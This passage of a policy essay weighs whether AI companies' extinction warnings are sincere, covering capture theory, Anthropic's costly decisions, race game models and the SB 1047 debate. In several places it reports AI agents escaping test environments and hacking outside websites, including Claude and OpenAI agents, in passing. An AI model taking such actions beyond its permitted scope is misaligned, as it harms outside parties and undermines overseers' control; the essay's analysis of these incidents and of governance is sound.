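The charge returned when Anthropic and OpenAI stepped up their warnings in September 2026. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told Garance Burke of the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, shortly before their planned stock market listings (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the conversation had again turned to existential risk at the expense of present dangers. Her main example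 was military AI, which is "already used to kill people".

The military use of AI is a good example of a neglected subject, because a law on catastrophic risk could leave it untouched. The Associated Press also listed hacking incidents, which are a weaker example. AI agents had recently got out of companies' test environments and broken into outside websites. People who fear a loss of control cite this kind of incident, so public concern about that danger should draw attention to the hacking.

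Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument as a claim about the effects of talking about existential risk, which supposedly brings in investment, lets executives dominate the debate while they argue for self-regulation, and turns public discussion and legislation towards the future. They replied that academics, politicians and philanthropists had signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives, and that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. These replies weaken the general argument, but a particular legislature may still have divided its time badly.

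The distraction theory has a bigger problem explaining the lobbying. A company that used catastrophic risk as a distraction should welcome laws that deal only with that risk, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which was largely such a law.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. In the classic version, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms support strict rules such as licensing because newcomers cannot afford to comply. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained that such rules find public support because people often want the protection regulation provides. He gave the example of London's weavers, who got a rule about cloth into the Magna Carta.

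Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists* takes its title from limits on alcohol sales in the United States. It explains that Baptists supported the limits for religious reasons, which supplied a respectable argument, while bootleggers supported them because they made money from illegal sales. In the case of AI, the Baptists would be researchers and campaigners who fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be large developers that hope to shut out smaller ones.

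In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues investigated how far people close to AI policy see this happening. In January and February 2024, Wei conducted 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei asked what policies companies wanted and showed interviewees a table of ways companies might influence policy. Two team members then independently categorized the answers.

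Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. One said that barriers to entry were not yet a goal because developers had not commercialised their products. Another said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps small firms out. The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

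The study by Wei and colleagues draws on only seventeen interviews and predates the fight over SB 1047. Its point about commercialisation no longer holds, since the leading developers now have large revenues to protect. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that shutting out small competitors was the industry's main aim in early 2024.

More recent proposals do not fit the classic version well either. Anthropic's June 2026 plan would apply only to very large developers, as would the hardest test in the FRONTIER Act. A company that wanted to crush start-ups would be unlikely to exempt them. One of the interviewees, a former congressional staffer, described a motive that is consistent with these exemptions. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends little on compliance while its competitors have to catch up. This motive could apply even when those competitors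 are also large.

The classic version of capture theory predicts that companies will support strict rules, so it cannot by itself explain why OpenAI and Google fought SB 1047, or why trade groups fought the RAISE Act. Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly, as any harmful policy that results from industry influence, including a weakened law. Their definition accounts for the opposition but no longer explains the warnings, because a company that wants weak rules would do better to call its product safe.

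### Goodwill without commitment

A company can also warn to look responsible. The 2023 statement on extinction, which commits its signers to nothing, suits this purpose well. Some experts in Wei's study similarly suspected that companies used voluntary commitments to show policymakers that developers were already being thoughtful, and so to set the agenda for later regulation.

Of the four versions, goodwill best fits the record from 2023 to 2025, at least for OpenAI and Google, because it explains why a company would warn in general terms and then resist a specific duty. It fits 2026 less well, since both Anthropic and OpenAI asked for binding rules that year. But the explanation can only be tested by what a company gives up, and asking for laws that Congress may never pass, like issuing warnings, requires giving up fairly little.

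### Alexander's rebuttal

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all three versions of the theory, advertising, distraction and capture, "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

One argument against the sales explanation is that experts without a stake in AI companies are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, and Jacob Coxon probably gave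 up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

Alexander's second reason is that the leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a debate about the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about his fear of an arms race between developers. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

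The 2013 transcript is about as strong as evidence of Amodei's sincerity could be, because he had nothing to sell at the time. The story about Hedley also supports his sincerity, but it reflects badly on OpenAI's leadership. Early belief in the risks does not guarantee later restraint. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic feels free to pursue its business interests aggressively because it believes in its own commitment to safety.

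Alexander's last reason is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". This is persuasive for regulatory capture, since a company that calls its own product a threat to humanity invites rules that would affect it first. It is less persuasive for the other plots, because the years before 2026 gave companies little reason to think that talking about a distant danger while lobbying against present duties would fail.

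The rebuttal therefore counts most against the claim that companies invented the danger. A sincere executive can still choose when and how loudly to voice a fear, and may do so when it helps sales. The distraction charge concerns where attention goes, so it could be right even if every warning were honest. Capture would also lead one to expect worried experts with nothing to gain, because in Yandle's theory the bootleggers need sincere Baptists. The evidence against capture comes from the bills and who opposed them. Alexander does not discuss the goodwill version separately, and a long-held belief shows little about how much a company will give up to act on it.

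### What Anthropic gave up

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the leak put Anthropic, which has a reputation for promoting safety, on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates complained the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

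Anthropic had publicly asked for a power to block dangerous deployments, but its draft bill would have required the Commerce Department to seek a federal court order, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue the order. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that such a substantial power needed protection against abuse. He also promised to revise the clauses that would override state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and objects that in an emergency the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards. A court requirement is a defensible safeguard, but it makes the blocking power weaker than most readers of Anthropic's June proposal would have expected.

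Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, found Cimino's answer evasive and listed nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct. Amodei responded on 21 October by listing nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe both sides of the exchange. The table covers all nine decisions, two of them in one row, and adds a sceptical reading of each.

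| Anthropic's decision | Cost to Anthropic | Why an insincere company might do the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported SB 53 | Political risk while AI regulation was unpopular | It already published a safety framework |
| Put strict biological safeguards on its models | Rivals use them as a selling point against it | Avoids blame for an attack |
| Held back its Mythos models from February to June | Much of a lead of several months | Avoids blame for a wave of hacking |
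| Published *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Possible friction with officials | Proposals are cheap |
| Fought the Defense Department | Government business | May please staff and some customers |
| Backed export controls and refused to sell to firms under Chinese control | Lost revenue | Export controls hold back Chinese competitors |
| Published detailed reports on its models | Work and unflattering publicity | Wins customers' trust |
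| Gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | A large sum | Charity also buys goodwill |

The delayed release of Mythos is the best item on the list. Anthropic first had these models in February 2026 but gave access only to a small group of cyber defence partners until it had stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of Anthropic's lead. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The four-month delay therefore amounted to roughly half of Anthropic's lead over GLM-5.3 in that skill. An insincere company might also have hesitated to release such a model, for fear of lawsuits or a government crackdown, but it would probably have looked for a quicker way to market.

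The biological safeguards are good evidence that Anthropic's warnings are sincere, because they lose it sales and annoy customers every day, and it could quietly loosen them. The dispute with the Defense Department was also expensive. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts that the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and that a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March. But that dispute was about how the government may use AI, so it is better evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for a principle than that its leaders fear extinction.

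Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were costly and does not regard any of them as a scheme, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. If so, the 10 percent in the worked example is too low for those decisions.

Some of Calvin's complaints are also weaker evidence than others. Four concern Anthropic's growth: a team designing its own chips, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the share of development work that its Claude model now leads. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. They do little to show whether he is sincere, because a cynic would pursue this growth and so would a sincere believer in his stated strategy, a "race to the top" in which a careful company has to stay at the frontier to raise standards for everyone.

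Critics also fault Anthropic for dropping its unilateral promises to slow down or stop, and for adding a compliance framework with no binding provisions on models it uses only internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary flexibility, but they make Anthropic's promises weaker evidence, since a promise is a credible signal only if breaking it hurts the company.

The most awkward evidence is a letter Anthropic sent to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that description. A company that used danger as advertising would have had no reason to play the incidents down, though one that wanted credit for general warnings without scrutiny of its own models might well have done so. Amodei conceded that Anthropic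 could have better handled the letter, the draft bill and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

Anthropic's leaders quite likely believe their warnings. The main evidence is the 2013 transcript and the Mythos delay. It is much less clear that Anthropic will give up whatever those warnings seem to require, and the draft bill is a reason to doubt it.

### Comparable acts at other companies

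The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is a recent pause in training its most advanced models, which spokesperson Liz Bourgeois confirmed to the Associated Press in September 2026. OpenAI representatives also said that they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. A longer pause would be stronger evidence that OpenAI believes its warnings. A few weeks without training its best models could weaken a company's competitive position, while a few days might only be time to fix problems after the hacking incidents. The same applies to Anthropic's later decision to delay a training run. The two companies now differ on export controls, since OpenAI has stopped supporting them, according to Mowshowitz.

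Comparable sacrifices by Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are harder to find. Some of these companies may have held back models or features without announcing it, but unannounced sacrifices can't persuade outsiders that a company is sincere. For Google and Microsoft, the public evidence is little more than their executives' signatures on the 2023 statement and a record of lobbying against binding rules. How much that record counts against their sincerity depends on whether a company that truly feared catastrophe might have lobbied the same way, as it might if a law would bind it but not its competitors.

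## Competition and the preference for rules that bind everyone

A company that fears a catastrophe may still refuse to slow down if it expects its competitors to carry on. It would lose its place in the market, and another company would build the dangerous model anyway, perhaps a few months later. According to this explanation, AI companies mean what they say about the danger and resist only limits that don't also bind their competitors.

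### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies each choose between developing AI carefully and developing it fast. The payoffs in the table are in arbitrary units that combine profit with safety. If both companies develop it fast, each gets little, because neither pulls ahead and an accident is more likely.

| This company | Its rival | Payoff without a rule | Payoff if every fast company pays a penalty of 2 |
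| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 |
| Careful | Fast | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | Careful | 4 | 2 |
| Fast | Fast | 1 | −1 |

Without a rule, going fast raises a company's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does, from 3 to 4 if the rival is careful and from 0 to 1 if the rival also goes fast. Both companies therefore go fast and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies.

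With the penalty, a company that goes fast gets 2 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and −1 instead of 0 if its rival is also fast. Both companies choose care, neither is penalized, and each gets 3. A company caught in such a race should therefore lobby for the penalty.

If the law penalises only one of the companies, that company will be careful and its rival will go fast. The bound company then gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get without any law, and its rival gets 4. So a company can consistently oppose a rule that binds only itself and support the same rule when it binds everyone, much as the chemical company DuPont came to support an ozone treaty that also bound its competitors.

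These payoffs assume that a company would want to race ahead if its rival held back, but a company that took its own warnings seriously might not. Suppose that whenever either company goes fast, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Going fast against a careful rival is then worth only 2.8 on average, less than the 3 each company gets when both are careful, so neither wants to be the first to go fast. But against a fast rival, going fast is still worth 0.7 on average, while being careful is worth 0. Each company will therefore be careful if it trusts the other to be careful, and will race if it doesn't.

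Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, found the same pattern in a more general model, in which each firm profits from being ahead but every advance raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profits, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh cite an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

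An executive who sees a high chance of catastrophe should therefore hesitate to call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is that large, the companies mostly need reliable evidence that their rivals have stopped, and punishment matters less. Fudenberg and Koh also found that this evidence has to arrive quickly, because with too long a delay there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

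### A foreign rival outside the law

Companies often point out that a domestic law would not bind their competitors abroad, especially in China. To include this in the two-company game, suppose that a foreign company takes the whole market with probability q if both domestic companies are careful, and never does if both go fast. Each domestic company then gets 3(1−q) on average under a law that makes both careful, and 1 without it. They are better off with the law when 3(1−q) is greater than 1, so when q is below two thirds. If q is 0.5, each company gets 1.5 under the law and should want it. If q is 0.8, each gets 0.6 and should oppose it.

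The assumption that the foreign company never wins against fast domestic ones favours opponents of the law. If the foreign company would win 30 percent of the time even without the law, then having no law is worth only 0.7, and the law remains the better choice until q reaches about 0.77. The competitive case against the law depends on how much it would raise the foreign company's chances, so a strong foreign rival is a poor argument against a law that would hardly slow anyone down.

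The threshold is as high as two thirds only because joint care is worth so much in this example. If it were worth 1.25 to each company instead of 3, the companies should reject the law whenever q exceeded 0.2. A law that adds little safety can therefore leave the companies worse off even when the foreign threat is modest.

A foreign rival also makes the law harder to enforce. At a q of 0.5, a domestic company that obeys the law gets 1.5. If it went fast alone, it would keep the foreign company out and get 4, or 2 after the penalty, so it would break the law. A penalty of 2 deters a company from breaking the law only while q is below one third. Above that, the domestic companies would need a larger penalty to make each other obey, even though both would still prefer the law to a race.

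The game also treats q as fixed, but how fast a foreign company moves may depend on what the domestic companies do. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, sets out the race as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes that description. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that people probably overestimate what the winner gains. If so, going fast at home is worth less than it seems, because it also speeds up the rival it was meant to beat.

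### The number of competitors and what they know

A race with more than two companies is usually more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and some upper limit, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone.

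A successful winner gets a payoff of 1. Each of the other teams gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity gives a team a reason to win that is unrelated to doing the job well.

When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The drawback of the cut matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in five when there are five teams. A team with many rivals therefore has less to lose by being careless. In this case, teams settle on a safety level equal to the upper limit of skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, or to 1, whichever is smaller.

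The table applies the paper's formulas to a case with maximum enmity and a skill limit of 2. A team at that limit gains twice as much from its skill as it could gain by dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

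Knowing more about skill increases the risk because a team can better judge how much safety it can maintain and still win. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. Halving enmity reduces the risk from 67 to 44 percent when there are five teams and each knows only its own skill. Adding teams increases the risk, with one exception. If teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking, more teams can reduce the risk, because the winner will probably be a very skilled team that had no need to skimp on safety.

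This result is limited as evidence against transparency, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for, because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so no team can respond to what another does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. The firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

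In this second model, secrecy is harmful because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. The second model seems closer to the present situation, since AI companies make such choices repeatedly and watch each other's releases. The older model may still be the better guide to the last stage of a race, when a company that expects to win permanently has no reason to care about later retaliation.

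Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. A firm that cared about the deaths as well would find it easier to slow down. Executives who say that AI could kill millions presumably care, which makes the lack of restraint before 2026 somewhat harder to explain by competition alone.

### Calls for a common limit in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. In the two-company game, a company gains by escaping such a rule if it is the only one bound by it.

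Competition explains the timing less well, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, though keeping it may have become harder as models approached the point where it would apply. OpenAI still describes a similar duty. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". This commitment is fairly loose, since OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient, but it suggests that a company can retain such a promise in writing while competing at the frontier.

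In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. It also argued that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This argument depends on the claim that a careful company should lead. A week later, according to Gizmodo, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when needed.

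Employees of frontier AI companies then jointly made the same argument. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them wrote that AI research might soon become automated and that progress could outrun human control. They said each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The statement appeared on 28 July and had more than 1,200 signers a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

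The signers asked only for the ability to slow down and left open whether anyone should use it. One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily, even before the government got involved. Competition doesn't prevent this, because designing a way to check a rival's training runs slows a company very little.

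In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki came close to describing OpenAI as a player in a prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to remain at the frontier, but that this did not mean he considered a great acceleration to be "the right collective action". In his view, no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted widely mandated safety standards for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

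About a week later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

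Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies. The other two steps depend on rivals. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. By September 2026, he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Unlike a unilateral pause, a universal rule offers the extra time while preserving these advantages.

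Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals favour Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is winning the race. A common speed limit does help whoever is ahead, because it makes overtaking harder. Yet Karpf also reports that Altman and Musk, whose companies he places behind Anthropic, responded favourably. Their support is only weak evidence that the plan does more than protect the leader, because praising an essay commits them to nothing.

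On 21 September, OpenAI proposed in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that the United States lead an effort to develop global standards for frontier models, building on the existing network of national AI safety institutes. The standards would cover how to measure the automation of AI research, when humans must review it and how to report incidents. Two days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

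But OpenAI specified that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Each government would decide whether to write them into law. The standards would therefore apply to everyone but would not be binding, and in the two-company game, a rule without a penalty leaves both companies going fast. Common measurements could still help if the danger is high enough that companies mainly need to trust each other. OpenAI had also asked Congress for mandatory national rules earlier that month, so the international proposal is only part of its position.

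### Laws that already bound the competitors

OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, a bill they should have welcomed if companies opposed only the rules that bound them alone. The bill would have applied to any developer of the largest models that did business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would all have faced the same duties. Kwon warned that the bill would drive companies out of the state, but a company that moved to Texas would have escaped the duties only by giving up its Californian business. Trade associations also fought New York's RAISE Act, which covered large developers as a group.

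OpenAI, Google and Meta's support for federal preemption in 2025 fits this explanation even less well. In the game, preemption removes a penalty that applies to everyone and replaces it with nothing. Fear of losing to a less careful American rival was therefore not a good argument for preemption, though companies had others, such as the cost of complying with many different state laws.

Defenders of the explanation can reply that SB 1047 would not have bound everyone who mattered. A Chinese developer that released its model for free download and did no business in California could have ignored it. Axios describes a fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, since freely downloadable Chinese models have been catching up. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but a weaker one to SB 1047, which set no limit on the pace of development.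 The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harm, follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely and undergo outside audits. Those duties probably would not have raised a foreign company's chances by much. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have lost its lead because of that ban, but only if its model was that dangerous.

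The objection about foreign competition is stronger if the bill would also have done little for safety, because even a small foreign advantage could then outweigh the benefit. Some opponents did think the bill was badly designed, but then their opposition rests mainly on its design, and competition is only a secondary reason.

A law can also apply to every company but restrain only some of them. In the two-company game, going fast brings an extra 1 whatever the rival does, so the expected penalty must be greater than 1 to deter it. With a penalty of 2, the state has to catch more than half of all violations. If it catches an open company reliably but a secretive one only a quarter of the time, the secretive company faces an expected penalty of 0.5 and goes fast. The open company is then in much the same position as if the law applied only to it.

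This could be a good reason for a careful company to distrust a weak law. Voluntary monitoring has the same problem. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for his embedded evaluators, but Karpf points out that they are in banks only because the government requires it. Karpf also expects outside evaluators to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic, since they would earn a fraction of what its staff do. Amodei did ask governments to make the evaluators compulsory for his competitors, so Karpf's charge that he trusts the industry to regulate itself is only partly fair.

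A company worried that its rivals would cheat should ask for stronger enforcement. Kwon's letter on SB 1047 instead objected to enforcement by state bodies and pointed to federal bills that would not have stopped a dangerous release. Some companies may have worried privately about uneven enforcement, but that concern doesn't match OpenAI's main argument.

The third reply concerns antitrust law, which gives companies a real reason not to agree on a pause among themselves. The Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause has this form. A company that pauses on its own is legally safe, because it has agreed to nothing. Separate contracts with a common auditor who can trigger pauses would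 be more defensible than a direct agreement, but still risky. Binding commitments, compliance checks and consequences for cheating would make a pause effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

A safety defense might fail in court. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. This is probably part of what Amodei meant when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

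Antitrust law can therefore explain why companies have not privately agreed to pause, but not why they would oppose a statute. Felstead points out that companies obeying a legal duty are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at specified levels of capability. A company that wants to pause but fears an antitrust suit has a strong reason to support a binding rule. SB 1047 did not require any agreement between competitors.

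Companies could instead ask for an exemption from antitrust law, which would let them set the terms of a slowdown themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse". Felstead is less hostile but also opposes a general exemption. He wants a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. A company's choice between an exemption and a statute is a useful test of what it wants, because only the statute would bind it if it later changed its mind.

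### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as showing that it believed in the five principles he wanted Congress to adopt.

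*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) models the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of its length. This estimate supports the claim that one company can do little to slow the frontier by itself, since its competitors keep training. It also makes the delay less impressive as a contribution to safety, although the time may still help Anthropic secure its own model. A six-week delay at every company would not necessarily postpone the danger by six weeks either, because smaller-scale research could continue everywhere.

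The delay is evidence against the strongest version of the competition argument. In the two-company game, a company that is careful while its rival goes fast loses everything, so it would never choose to be careful alone. Anthropic chose to be careful alone for a limited time, the same year it abandoned its promise to pause unilaterally. OpenAI had also paused training after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Real companies can decide how much to slow down and for how long, and both apparently judged that they could pause briefly without losing too much.

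A year-long pause might be different, and the companies' appeal to competition is believable there. But unless a model proved too dangerous to release, SB 1047's protocols and audits would probably have delayed a company by less than Anthropic's six weeks. Fear of falling behind is therefore a weak explanation for the opposition to SB 1047, though it explains the refusal to promise an open-ended pause much better.

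## Disagreement over which rules would work

Opponents of a safety bill can object that it would achieve little or that it would cost too much, and SB 1047 drew both objections. The objection about cost gets weaker as the danger grows. Suppose an executive sees a 5 percent chance of a disaster that kills a million people. A law that cut this chance to 4.95 percent would save 500 lives on average, so the cost to business would have to be very large to outweigh it. But a greater danger does not improve a law that would achieve nothing or push companies towards the wrong precautions. Objections about effectiveness are therefore easier to reconcile with the companies' public warnings than objections about cost.

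### What SB 1047 required

As of June 2024, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). It required developers to have a safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down, and it banned them from releasing unreasonably risky models. The protocol had to specify tests and provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Developers also had to secure a model against theft and misuse before training it and, from 2028, get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing it.

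A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit the auditors and review the developers' yearly certifications. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. The bill also required incident reports within 72 hours, protected whistleblowers and made cloud providers check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The committee called these requirements "not onerous", because the risk assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do, but conceded that "the devil will be in the details".

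### Fixed rules or flexible standards

A fixed rule specifies which tests a developer must run, while a flexible standard requires reasonable care and leaves the choice of tests open. Companies know exactly how to comply with a fixed rule, but it can go out of date within months.

Anthropic (2024) made the best case for flexibility in a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own safety policy, yet they still found many ambiguities in it during the first product launch it covered. If the company could not get its own policy right at the first attempt, it argued, a state agency was unlikely to do better and might lock the industry into poor practices. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, made a related complaint when he wrote that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist",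 according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

Other opponents wanted the bill to be more specific. More than 130 start-up founders and the incubator Y Combinator warned that its "vague language" could destroy California's technology industry, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). No draft could fully satisfy both groups, because spelling out the tests would have addressed the founders' complaint but made Anthropic's problem worse. Anthropic's argument was the better one for a young field, but it applied mainly to the state's guidance and power to punish, since the bill already let developers choose their own tests.

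### Duties before harm or liability after it

Anthropic wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe. A developer would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but could decide what was in it. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that this would give companies a reason to find precautions that work, including ones no legislator had thought of.

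The limit on what a company can pay weakens this incentive considerably. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of $100 billion in damage from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents $500 million of damage on average, so society should want it. But a company that could pay at most $5 billion would reduce its expected liability by only $25 million, so it would save money by skipping the precaution. A duty that applies before any harm avoids this problem, provided the state can tell which precautions work. Anthropic made an exception for imminent catastrophic risks, for which it accepted enforcement before harm occurs.

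Meta objected to liability itself. GovTech reported its complaint that the bill put "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who could be liable for how someone else used their technology. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, replied that a company that imposes a severe risk on the public without good justification should take responsibility for the consequences. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another sponsor, told The Markup that nearly all other American products already face this standard and that "liability is alien to tech".

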